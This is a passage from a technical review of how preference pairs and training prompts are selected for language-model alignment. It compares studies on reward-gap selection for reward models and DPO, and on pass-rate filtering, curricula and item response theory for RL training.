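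The Bradley–Terry loss allows for these reversals. A simple reward model that had to give all 1,000 near-ties the same gap would settle near 0.2, the correct value, because 55% of the labels favour the better response. But a network with billions of weights can fit each pair separately, so it may memorise the 450 reversed labels.

The same probabilities show how much a label teaches on average. Let g be the true gap and m the gap that the model in training currently predicts. A label for the better response pushes m up with a strength of σ(−m), and a label for the worse one pushes it down with a strength of σ(m). Weighting each push by how often it happens gives an average of

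σ(g)σ(−m) − σ(−g)σ(m) = σ(g) − σ(m)

When m is still 0 for both kinds of pair, every label pushes with a strength of 0.5. The pushes on the near-tie mostly cancel, leaving an average of 0.05 in the right direction, while the clear win averages 0.45. Once the model has learned the clear win and m has reached 3, the average push from that pair is about zero. The formula contains two different gaps, and much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different ones.

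### The case for near-ties

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, base their case for small gaps on the size of the updates. In DPO, the update from a pair is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the implicit gap, multiplied by how strongly that gap responds to a change in the weights. The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.002 at a gap of 6. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore barely changes the weights, yet takes as much compute as any other.

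The reward gap for each pair came from comparing the probabilities of a DPO-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model with those of its earlier, fine-tuned version. Reward models trained on the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps in each of four datasets, which ranged from 61,000 to 385,000 pairs, scored 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench than reward models trained on random subsets of the same size. Training on the full data still gave better results for three of the four datasets.

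The results for DPO policies were more favourable. Qi and colleagues tested them on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's answers. On every dataset, their selection method gave a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers, about one point higher than random selection and at least as high as training on the full data. On one dataset, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full data.

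The gradient argument is weaker evidence than these results. The gap used to select pairs comes from the selecting model, not the model being trained. When DPO starts, the policy is identical to its reference model, so its own implicit gap is 0 and σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair. A large update also helps only if it goes in the right direction, and on a near-tie it often doesn't.

Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, which is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. Their list therefore starts with pairs where the selecting model scores the *rejected* response higher, and these need not be near-ties. Suppose the true rewards differ by 0.2 in 500 pairs and by 3 in another 500, and the ranking used those true rewards. The lowest 10% would contain about 24 pairs with the large gap and 76 with the small one, and all 100 would have reversed labels.

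Since the real subsets were useful, the selector's disagreements with the labels must often have been its own errors. But the very lowest-ranked pairs may be less useful. On SHP, a human-labelled dataset, the lowest 10% gave a RewardBench score of 70.6%, while the lowest 5% gave 62.8%, well below the score from a random 10%. That 5% is still about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data is probably not the whole explanation. Length also matters, since choosing the longest pairs achieved a little over a quarter of the method's improvement over random selection on the Skywork data.

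### The case for clear wins

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue that wide reward gaps are better. Training treats the single label on each comparison as certain, whereas the ideal loss would weight the two possible labels by their probabilities, p and 1 − p. They conclude that the squared difference between the two losses shrinks as the gap widens and p approaches 1.

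The derivation doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it averages two factors separately although both depend on the gap. For a single pair, the losses differ by (1 − p) × gap, which is 0.09 at a gap of 0.2, rises to 0.28 near 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at 3. By this measure, a near-tie is less distorted than a fairly clear win.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's human-labelled data, used it to measure the absolute reward gap between the two responses in each pair, and had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the narrowest. Reward models trained only on narrow-gap pairs were less than 50% accurate.

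Lin and colleagues then kept the 40% to 60% of pairs with the largest reward gaps, trained new reward models on them and used those models to train policies with PPO. In the best results from several cut-offs, the policies' win rates against the dataset's preferred responses were 5 to 11 points higher than with the full data. The new reward models ranked unseen pairs about as accurately as models trained on random subsets, but gave larger reward gaps between the two responses. Larger rewards make PPO's penalty on drift relatively weaker, so some of the improvement may come from optimising the policy more strongly for reward, which a team could also do by lowering the penalty's weight.

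#### Noise that shrinks the reward

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to prefer wide gaps. Suppose a pair has a true gap of 2, but an error in the labeller's judgement adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. The better response then wins either 98% or 50% of the time, an average of 74%, and a reward model fitted to these labels would estimate a gap of about 1.05. Errors of this kind pull the learned weights towards zero. Pairs with wide observed gaps tend to be those where the error favoured the winner, so training on them has the opposite effect and inflates the weights. The two biases may not cancel exactly. *Less is More* also notes that training on cleanly separated pairs needs early stopping or a penalty on large weights.

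The selection method BeeS measures reward gaps with an outside reward model from Skywork and with the implicit reward of a small model trained by DPO on 2,000 pairs from the dataset in question. The two measures correlated only weakly. BeeS converts each gap to a probability that the label is right and combines the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so a pair needs support from both measures.

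The most useful part of the paper for this dispute separates near-ties from pairs whose measured reward gap contradicts the label. The table gives GPT-4-judged win rates for a 3-billion-parameter policy trained on 2,000 pairs of each kind.

| Pairs used | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Implicit gap most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
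| Implicit gap near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit gap most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Outside gap most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Both gaps combined (BeeS) | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All the data | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Compared with random selection, choosing near-ties lowered scores by 3 to 6 points, while choosing contradicted pairs lowered them by 27 to 52. A study that groups both kinds as "hard" will mostly measure the effect of the contradicted pairs. The table also shows that choosing clear wins can lower scores, since the pairs with the widest implicit gaps did much worse than random pairs on the Reddit summaries.

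#### When the gap is known or controlled

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues try to isolate the effect of difficulty by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. Teams that need to train a reward model would rarely have one. Easier pairs, those with wider reward gaps, gave better results in reward-model training, DPO and GRPO. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. The advantage was largest for small models and persisted when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates. If the oracle also decides which response wins, even near-ties are labelled correctly, so label noise cannot be the only reason they are less useful.

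A wider reward gap isn't always better, though. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and built 21 datasets by pairing responses from different points in the score distribution. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a response two standard deviations above the prompt's average score with a response two standard deviations below it gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%. Pairing the best response with the worst gave 43.1%, and pairing the best with a response two standard deviations above average gave 25.9%.

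These datasets also show that the win rate depends on more than the gap. With the gap held at two standard deviations, the win rate rose from 38.8% to 43.7% and then 47.8% as both responses moved up the scale. Widening the gap from two to four standard deviations while keeping the chosen response two above average barely changed the win rate (47.8%, 47.7% and 48.2%). In ordinary datasets, the chosen response is probably better in wide-gap pairs than in near-ties, so selecting wide gaps may help partly because it selects better chosen responses.

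### Pairs that exceed the model's capacity

A pair may be correctly labelled and still be too hard for a given model, for instance if the worse response contains a subtle error in a proof. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that such pairs harm training. They followed 300 test pairs through 40 DPO runs with four models and recorded when the model in each run began to rank each pair correctly. The order was similar across runs, so a pair's difficulty isn't specific to one run.

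To select pairs, they used a measure that took less compute. They trained a model on half the dataset, calculated its loss on each pair in the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped and with new splits until every pair had three scores. Training only on the easier half of UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs with AI ratings, raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Ordering the pairs from easy to hard gave little improvement over just leaving out the hard ones.

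The evidence for capacity comes from three sizes of Qwen-2.5 trained on a separate dataset of 7,000 pairs. The model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and the one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. Label noise alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, because the same labels are wrong for every model. Still, this is one small dataset, the percentages come from curves fitted to scattered scores, and larger models may also cope better with wrong labels.

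Gao and colleagues also tried to rule out noise by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. This test can detect labels that are mostly wrong, but not labels that are close to random. If 45% of the labels on near-ties favour the worse response, reversing them raises that share to 55%. So noise and capacity both remain possible explanations for the harm.

### Keeping near-ties and changing the loss

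Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, accept that near-ties are bad for DPO but attribute the problem to DPO itself. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. If training halves the probability of the chosen response and quarters that of the rejected one, the loss falls even though the model is now less likely to give the chosen response. Pang and colleagues argue that this problem, known as likelihood displacement, is worst when the two responses are similar.

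MixDPO first trains with DPO on the pairs whose AI ratings differ by at least 0.5. It then uses the remaining 7,387 pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. This should also make reversed labels less harmful. If two good responses differ by 0.2 in reward, imitating the worse one lowers the reward by only 0.2. This doesn't help if both responses are bad, because the model then learns to imitate a bad response whichever one is labelled as chosen.

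With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO, but it scored lower on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts (16.6% against 20.4%). In a separate comparison, Pang and colleagues kept the DPO stage the same and changed only how they handled the near-ties. Fine-tuning on the near-ties gave a higher length-controlled win rate than discarding them or continuing with DPO.

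The method is sensitive to the cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the win rate to 6.5%. Raising it to 1.5, which sends about half the data to fine-tuning, lowered the win rate to 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training. Fine-tuning comes after DPO, so a long fine-tuning stage may undo DPO's gains.

### A wide gap as a sign of a bad prompt

In *R.I.P.*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use the reward gap to judge prompts. They reason that an unclear prompt makes a model guess what the user wants, so its responses vary widely and some are very poor. They generated 64 responses to each of 20,000 real user prompts, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best response with the worst (the rejected one). They kept a prompt only if its rejected response was in the upper half of the dataset for both reward and length and its reward gap was in the lower half.

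Only 4,538 prompts passed the filter, and training on them raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 48.4% to 57.8%. The filter also worked for a 70-billion-parameter model and for HelpSteer2, where people had rated the responses.

Each pair here sets the best of 64 responses to a prompt against the worst. If rewards follow a bell curve, the two are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average. A "small gap" therefore means that responses to the prompt vary little in quality, and the result is not evidence in favour of near-ties.

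The gap was also the weakest of the three signals. Two large language models rated 22.9% of the original prompts as low quality. Filtering by gap reduced this to 17.7%, while filtering by the rejected response's reward reduced it to 10.4%. Filtering by the rejected response's reward is related to selecting prompts by their mean reward, which is more common in policy training. Together, the three filters also removed every prompt the raters classed as unsafe, 12% of the original total, because refusals tend to be short and score poorly. Yu and colleagues consider this a benefit, but a team that wants its model to learn when to refuse would need those prompts.

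### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Whose gap | What they trained | Data kept | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | An 8B model aligned beforehand (implicit, signed) | 2B reward model, 8B DPO policy | Lowest 10% of 61,000–385,000 pairs | Random 10%, all data | Better than random; at least level with all data for policies, usually worse for reward models |
| Lin and colleagues | A reward model trained on the same data (absolute) | Reward models and 3B–7B policies | Widest 40–60% of about 120,000 pairs | Random subsets, all data | 5–11 points above all data |
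| Deng and colleagues | An outside reward model and a small DPO model, combined | 3B–14B DPO policies | Widest 2,000 or about 6,000 pairs | Random subsets, all data | Better than all data in nearly every test |
| Wibisono and colleagues | An oracle reward model | Reward models, DPO and GRPO policies | Widest 20% | Harder pairs, all data | Often level with all data or better |
| Xiao and colleagues | An outside reward model | 7B–8B DPO policies | One pair per prompt from 200 responses | Best against worst | Wide but not extreme gaps did best |
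| Gao and colleagues | Models trained on the other half of the data (implicit, through the loss) | 7B–9B DPO policies | Easiest 50% of 61,000 pairs | All data | 7–12 points higher |
| Pang and colleagues | An AI judge's ratings | 7B–8B policies | All 61,000 pairs, with fine-tuning on the closest | DPO on all data | Better on AlpacaEval 2; mixed on Arena-Hard |
| Yu and colleagues | An outside reward model, best minus worst response | 8B and 70B DPO policies | 4,538 of 20,000 prompts (8B) | All prompts | 9 points higher |

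Qi's group and Gao's disagree most sharply. Both worked with UltraFeedback, but Gao's group discarded the kind of pair that Qi's group kept. Gao's loss is −log σ(m), which falls as the implicit gap m rises, so pairs with a high loss are those with a low signed gap.

The results probably differ because the models that measured the gaps were trained on different data. Gao's selectors had trained on the other half of the same dataset. If such a model ranks a pair against its label, the pair conflicts with the rest of the data, either because the label is wrong or because the distinction is too fine. Deng's small selector had also trained on the dataset it was scoring, and the pairs with the most negative gaps gave very bad results. Qi's selector learned its preferences from other data, so its low gaps may mark pairs that contain new information.

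A selector trained on other data also makes more mistakes. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implicit rewards generalize less well to unfamiliar data than the scores of a dedicated reward model. Many of the pairs that Qi's selector misranked could therefore have correct labels. Running both kinds of selector on the same pairs would test this explanation.

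Several of the other disagreements shrink once we separate the two gaps in the formula σ(g) − σ(m). Qi argues that the model's own gap m should be small, while Lin's and Wibisono's results favour a large true gap g. Both can be right, and the best pair would then have a winner that is obvious to a good judge but that the model does not yet clearly prefer. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, build their selection metric on this idea. It favours pairs where an explicit reward model's gap most exceeds the policy's current implicit gap. They report better results than with either gap alone, across several base models and training objectives.

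How well near-ties work also depends on the starting model. Deng's group selected a set of near-ties by text similarity instead of reward gap. For Llama-3-8B with only basic fine-tuning, these pairs gave length-controlled win rates 3 to 10 points below those from pairs with wide external or implicit reward gaps. For the more thoroughly trained Instruct version, the near-ties came within about two points of the wide-gap pairs and sometimes beat them. These results agree with Gao's account and with Wibisono's finding that small models benefit most from easy pairs.

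Some of the reported gains also depend on whether the scoring corrects for length. When Pang's group reran Gao's method on Llama-3-8B, its raw win rate was 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for DPO, but its length-corrected win rate was slightly lower than DPO's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses.

For a team with a fixed dataset and a small or lightly trained model, the evidence favours first removing pairs whose labels a good outside reward model contradicts, then choosing pairs with fairly wide reward gaps. The case for pairs with small gaps is strongest when the model is already capable and the labels are reliable.

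### Could discrimination find the useful near-ties?

Some near-ties contain a real difference that a capable judge would notice, and others contain none. The reward gap is small in both cases, but discrimination might separate the two kinds. It can be estimated from a panel of models, as in Land and Bikel's search for wrong labels. The figures below are hypothetical rates of agreement with the label, where guessing gives 50%.

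| Pair | Agreement in the weaker half of the panel | Agreement in the stronger half | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine difference, right label | 50% | 80% | Rises |
| Fine difference, wrong label | 50% | 20% | Falls |
| No real difference | 50% | 50% | Flat |

Discrimination could work in principle, provided that the fit allows negative values and the panel is large. With 80 models, the difference between 50% and 80% is about three standard errors, enough to separate most useful pairs from flat ones, but with 12 models it is barely more than one. Gao's 40 runs don't establish whether discrimination works, because each test pair had the same label in every run, so a wrong label would look consistently hard.

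The estimate also describes a single labelled pair rather than the whole prompt. When annotators choose at random on an unclear prompt, strong reward models may still agree about which response is better. Some of the prompt's pairs will then have rising curves and others falling ones, depending on which response each label happened to favour. A bias shared by the strong models would also distort the estimates.

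A convincing study would have to compare near-ties that differ in discrimination and in little else:

1. Take about 10,000 human-labelled near-ties, as measured by an outside reward model, that no member of the panel has trained on.
2. Estimate each pair's discrimination from 60 to 80 reward models and AI judges, built by at least ten organisations.
3. Form sets of 2,000 pairs with high discrimination, with low discrimination and at random. Add a set whose labels the ten strongest panel members support, and a set of clear wins. Match the sets on length, source of prompts and quality of the chosen response.
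4. Train a small and a large model on each set, several times, for the same number of steps.
5. Collect ten new labels for every pair in the high- and low-discrimination sets, and repeat the training with the shares of votes in place of the single labels.
6. Test the models on new human comparisons, with near-ties and clear wins scored separately.

Discrimination would be worth estimating if the first set beat both the random near-ties and the much simpler set to build, the one supported by the ten strongest models. The new labels would help show whether near-ties do harm because of noise or model capacity. If the new labels removed most of the harm, noise was the main cause. If near-ties still held back the small model but not the large one, Gao's explanation would look right. The new labels would cost about $52,000, at $1.30 per comparison.

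## Choosing and ordering prompts for policy training

In the practice stage, generating the policy's answers takes the most computer time. Most methods for reducing that time pick prompts of medium difficulty for the current policy. This rule has a clear rationale and fairly good evidence in mathematics. For open-ended prompts, the recommendations from two of the main studies are nearly opposite.

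### When all the answers get the same reward

GRPO gives every answer in a group zero credit if all the rewards in the group are equal. For a prompt with pass rate p and a group of eight answers, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Pass rate | Chance that all eight rewards are equal | p(1 − p) | Average size of a credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 0.09 | 0.42 |
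| 0.25 or 0.75 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.25 | 0.93 |

The last column ignores the sign of each credit and counts groups with equal rewards as zero. Larger groups help, as using 16 answers instead of eight reduces the 43% to 19%.

A group with equal rewards can also harm training. GRPO's loss usually includes a penalty on drift from a reference model, and when equal rewards make all the credits zero, the penalty is the only term left. *AdaCuRL* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the update then pulls the policy back towards the reference model and can undo what it has learned. The method therefore leaves out the penalty for these groups.

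Extra rewards can hide the problem. Many training runs also give points for correct formatting, so eight wrong answers can get different totals and therefore nonzero credits. These credits train the policy in formatting instead of mathematics. Li and colleagues found that the format reward came to dominate the credits, and dropped it after 64 training steps.

### The argument for a pass rate of one half

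Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the learning signal from a prompt follows p(1 − p). They start from the ideal policy in the theory behind DPO, the one that best trades off reward against drift. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty on drift. They then measure how far the ideal policy is from the starting one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a prompt with pass rate p, it is

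KL = ln(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β

When β is large, this is approximately

p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The divergence is zero if the policy always fails, because there are no right answers to make more likely, or always succeeds, because there are no wrong ones to avoid. It is largest at a pass rate of 0.5 under the approximation.

Bae and colleagues present the second formula as a lower bound, but their proof needs 1/β to be small. At a pass rate of 0.5, the approximation gives 0.125 and the exact formula 0.120 when β = 1, but 12.5 and 4.3 when β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the exact divergence is largest at a pass rate of about 0.1. GRPO runs commonly use even smaller β, so the argument taken literally would favour much harder prompts.

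A simpler argument does support choosing prompts with pass rates near 0.5. Training changes the policy in small steps, and if we write the pass rate p as σ(z), a small increase in z raises p by about p(1 − p) times that increase. The same increase in z therefore raises the pass rate nearly three times as much at 0.5 as at 0.1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows this difference because it enlarges the credits in groups where most responses pass or most fail. In the table, the average credit at 0.1 is 45% of its size at 0.5, while p(1 − p) at 0.1 is only 36% of its value at 0.5.

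#### Filtering during training

To filter prompts in Bae and colleagues' experiments, the policy writes 16 fresh answers to each one, and a prompt enters the batch only if the share of right answers is within a set range. Filtering continues until the batch holds 16 prompts. Their illustration of the method uses a range of 0.25 to 0.75, and their experiments test several others. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for a model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 20.2% before reinforcement learning.

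| Prompts kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (ordinary GRPO) | 26.3% |
| All except those with no right answers | 24.9% |
| All except those with no wrong answers | 24.2% |
| Pass rate strictly between 0 and 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the 0.3–0.7 range raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%. The paper's headline gain of 12 points on one benchmark, AMC, is measured against the model before any reinforcement learning. The gain over ordinary GRPO was 4.8 points, or about two of AMC's 40 problems.

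Both one-sided filters did worse than no filter, although the p(1 − p) argument implies they should have helped, since each replaces useless groups with useful ones. Bae and colleagues suggest that the policy needs a balance of successes to reinforce and failures to penalise. The differences may also be partly due to chance, because one of the five benchmarks has only 30 problems, and a single problem there moves the overall average by 0.7 points.

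Filtering also adds computation, because the policy has to generate answers to prompts that the filter then rejects. Training with the narrowest range passed ordinary GRPO's best result in less than half as many updates, but filling each batch from so narrow a range can take long enough to make the whole run slower.

### Measuring ability and changing it

In the Rasch model, p(1 − p) is also the Fisher information of one answer about a respondent's ability. Both results come from the slope of a logistic curve. But Fisher information describes how well an answer measures a fixed ability, while the training argument concerns how far the policy can move. A prompt's value for measurement differs from its value for training in several situations.

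A pass rate of one half can come from luck. If the policy guesses on a true-or-false question, it is right about half the time. This pass rate gives the largest possible p(1 − p), and GRPO will reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses. A two-parameter fit to the answers of many models would give this question a discrimination near zero, and therefore almost no information. The information formula is the better guide here, although it needs answers from a panel of models. A faulty checker can also produce a misleading pass rate of one half.

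High discrimination may be less useful for training than for testing, provided the prompts are sound. To go from a pass rate of 0.25 to 0.75, a policy needs to gain only 1.1 units of ability on a prompt with a discrimination of 2, but 4.4 units on one with a discrimination of 0.5. When a prompt's difficulty matches the policy's ability, the more discriminating prompt provides 16 times as much information for a test, but the less discriminating one stays in the filter's range for four times as large a gain in ability.

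The formulas also imply different treatment of prompts that the policy always fails. An adaptive test can skip such an item permanently, but a trainer should keep it and try it again later, because the policy may have improved enough by then to solve it occasionally.

Neither formula accounts for how training on one prompt affects performance on others. A policy can learn a lot about one problem without getting better at the rest, and p(1 − p) would be the same whether or not the learning carried over.

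### Estimating pass rates while the policy changes

A filter needs an estimate of each prompt's pass rate, which changes during training. *AdaCuRL* and several other methods therefore try to keep difficulty matched to the current model. A ranking based on the starting model becomes less accurate as training changes the policy, a problem that *Learning Like Humans* (2025) calls "Difficulty Shift". Its method re-ranks only the next batch of prompts, which takes much less compute than re-ranking the whole dataset.

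#### Fresh answers and their sampling error

The most direct estimate of a prompt's pass rate is the share of correct answers in a fresh sample. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of answers. At a pass rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with eight answers, 0.125 with 16 and 0.05 with 100.

With eight answers per prompt, a filter of 0.25 to 0.75 keeps a prompt if two to six answers are right. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.1 is kept 19% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 0.5 is dropped 7% of the time. These mistakes matter little in online filtering, because the policy trains on the same answers that the filter counted. Even when a hard prompt is kept by luck, its answers include both right and wrong ones.

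The error in these estimates matters more when a team uses them to rank a dataset before training. Li and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by estimating in two stages. The model first writes five answers to every problem, which is enough to sort the problems into three rough groups. It then writes 100 answers to each problem in a smaller sample from those groups, and the researchers drop problems with a failure rate below 5% or above 95%.

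Even a careful ranking made before training may not help much. When Bae and colleagues applied the 0.2–0.8 range in advance, with or without sorting the prompts by difficulty, average accuracy was between 26.3% and 28.4%. It was 29.8% when they applied the same range during training.

#### A target that moves with the policy

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, keep each problem's difficulty fixed and update a single number instead. Their method, AdaRFT, gives each maths problem a difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of 128 attempts that a separate 7-billion-parameter model got wrong. The target difficulty starts at 0. At each step the policy trains on the 1,024 problems closest to the target, which then moves by

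50 × tanh(2(R − 0.5))

where R is the share of answers that were right. If R is 0.7, the target rises by 19 points, and if R is 0.3, it falls by 19. The tanh function keeps the jumps from becoming too large.

This is close to adaptive testing, which keeps the items' difficulties fixed and updates the estimate of the respondent's ability. It also largely avoids the sampling error, since the share of correct answers among 1,024 has a standard error below 0.02. But it assumes that the problems have roughly the same order of difficulty for the policy as for the model that scored them.

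Shi and colleagues trained two models on three sets of 10,000 problems, one mostly hard, one mostly easy and one evenly spread in difficulty. After 100 steps, AdaRFT's accuracy was 0.7 to 3.9 points higher than that of ordinary PPO. PPO needed 27% to 72% more steps to reach the accuracy that AdaRFT had partway through training. Easy problems have shorter answers, so most of AdaRFT's steps were slightly faster. The researchers also tried other target success rates, but 0.5 gave the best results.

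They also tested filtering in advance, by removing problems that the model solved in at most 10% or at least 90% of 40 attempts. In five of the six set-ups, this was slower than running PPO on all the problems. The filter removed a large share of the data, including hard problems that the policy might have learned to solve later.

The paper probably underestimates how many attempts a stable difficulty score needs. Scores from 64 attempts were within 0.05 of the score from all 128 more than 90% of the time. But those 64 attempts were half of the 128, so the two scores were not independent. For a problem with a true pass rate of 0.5, a score from 64 new attempts would be within 0.05 of that rate only about 60% of the time.

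As a cheaper alternative, Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each problem's difficulty. The ratings correlated at −0.32 with the share of successful attempts, about the same as difficulty levels from a mathematics community (−0.34). They consider this good enough for scheduling, but the ratings account for only about a tenth of the variation in success rate between problems.

#### A model that predicts the pass rate

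In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a value model, a second network that predicts the current policy's pass rate from the prompt. They update it alongside the policy and choose prompts with a predicted pass rate near 0.5. The policy generates answers only to the chosen prompts, so none are discarded. Selecting prompts this way was 12.1 times faster than filtering by generated answers on one maths dataset and 16.9 times faster on another, though these figures exclude the rest of training. The method either had the best accuracy or reached comparable accuracy in much less time.

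Later papers use Prompt Curriculum Learning as a baseline, and their results suggest that choosing prompts with an estimated difficulty near 0.5 is a good rule but not the best one. *Actor-Curator* (2026) selects problems by how much they are likely to improve the policy, and got better results than Prompt Curriculum Learning with a 3-billion-parameter model. *HeaPA* (2026) tested a version of Prompt Curriculum Learning that uses the policy itself to estimate difficulty. This version did much better than ordinary GRPO on one maths dataset, but HeaPA did better still by also adding new problems to the pool during training.

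A batch of prompts with predicted pass rates near 0.5 may also contain many similar problems, as in active learning. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* addresses this by choosing prompts one at a time. Each prompt is scored on how close its predicted pass rate is to 0.5, with a bonus for differing from the prompts already in the batch.

Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a prompt's wording is to the policy, is another signal that needs no answers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) starts with low-perplexity prompts and gradually moves to high-perplexity ones. Perplexity may be only a rough guide to difficulty, since a famous unsolved problem can have familiar wording.

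#### Keeping a running record

A trainer can also combine the results from each time a prompt comes up. MoPPS, a method that *Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses as a baseline, keeps a Beta distribution over each prompt's possible pass rates. If every pass rate is equally plausible at first, two correct answers out of eight give a distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

MoPPS then selects questions by posterior sampling. It draws a pass rate for each question at random from that question's distribution and chooses questions as if the draws were correct. Questions with few answers have wide distributions, so they are occasionally selected even if their average pass rate looks unpromising.

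Running records include answers from older versions of the policy, so older answers should count for less. If the policy gets two of eight answers right early on and six of eight right a few hundred steps later, the combined counts give a pass rate of 0.5, although the current rate is probably closer to 0.75.

*Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts with a pass rate near 0.5 and has the policy write new answers to them. Accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training at first, but with heavy reuse it levelled off early and ended at about the same level. The policy likely had little left to learn from the same prompts after repeated practice.

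### Item response theory in training

The methods described so far use pass rates from one model. In *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation* (2020), John Lalor and Hong Yu instead used IRT to order training data. They estimated each example's difficulty from the answers of many models. During training, they repeatedly estimated the ability of the model being trained and gave it only examples whose difficulty did not exceed its ability.

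Their models were text classifiers trained on correct labels, which makes the problem quite different from GRPO's. A classifier can learn from an example it always gets wrong, because the label supplies the right answer. Their rule also keeps every easy example, while a filter based on p(1 − p) would drop those the model always gets right.

#### Does practice at one level help at another?

An easy-to-hard curriculum assumes that practice on easier problems helps with harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with IRT difficulties. The researchers collected the answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six benchmarks, fitted the Rasch model, and divided each benchmark into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group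 at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

Training usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, models trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but their performance fell quickly from the middle of the range upwards. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest groups made the models worse at easy questions than they were without training. The pattern also varied between models. On GSM8K, training carried over to other groups moderately well for Qwen models but hardly at all for Llama models.

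These groups were small. A tenth of GSM8K is 132 questions, and a tenth of MuSR, the smallest benchmark, is 76. Training on so few questions for five rounds may produce narrow learning however difficult the questions are. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may generalize better.

It's not clear how much IRT contributed. If all the models answered every question in a benchmark, a simple count of failures would have produced the same ten groups. The large panel of models was probably the more important improvement. It showed, for example, that difficulty for language models correlates only weakly with most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on MATH.

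Kordi and colleagues also describe a conflicting result from a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues, in which GRPO training on the hardest examples consistently did better than training on all the data. This may be because a low but non-zero pass rate has a long way to rise, so a problem with such a rate provides useful groups for longer than one the policy has nearly mastered.

Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether a curriculum based on IRT difficulty would work better. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, the newest direct use of IRT in policy training, applies it to the criteria for grading answers, not to choosing prompts.

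### Hard prompts without a checker

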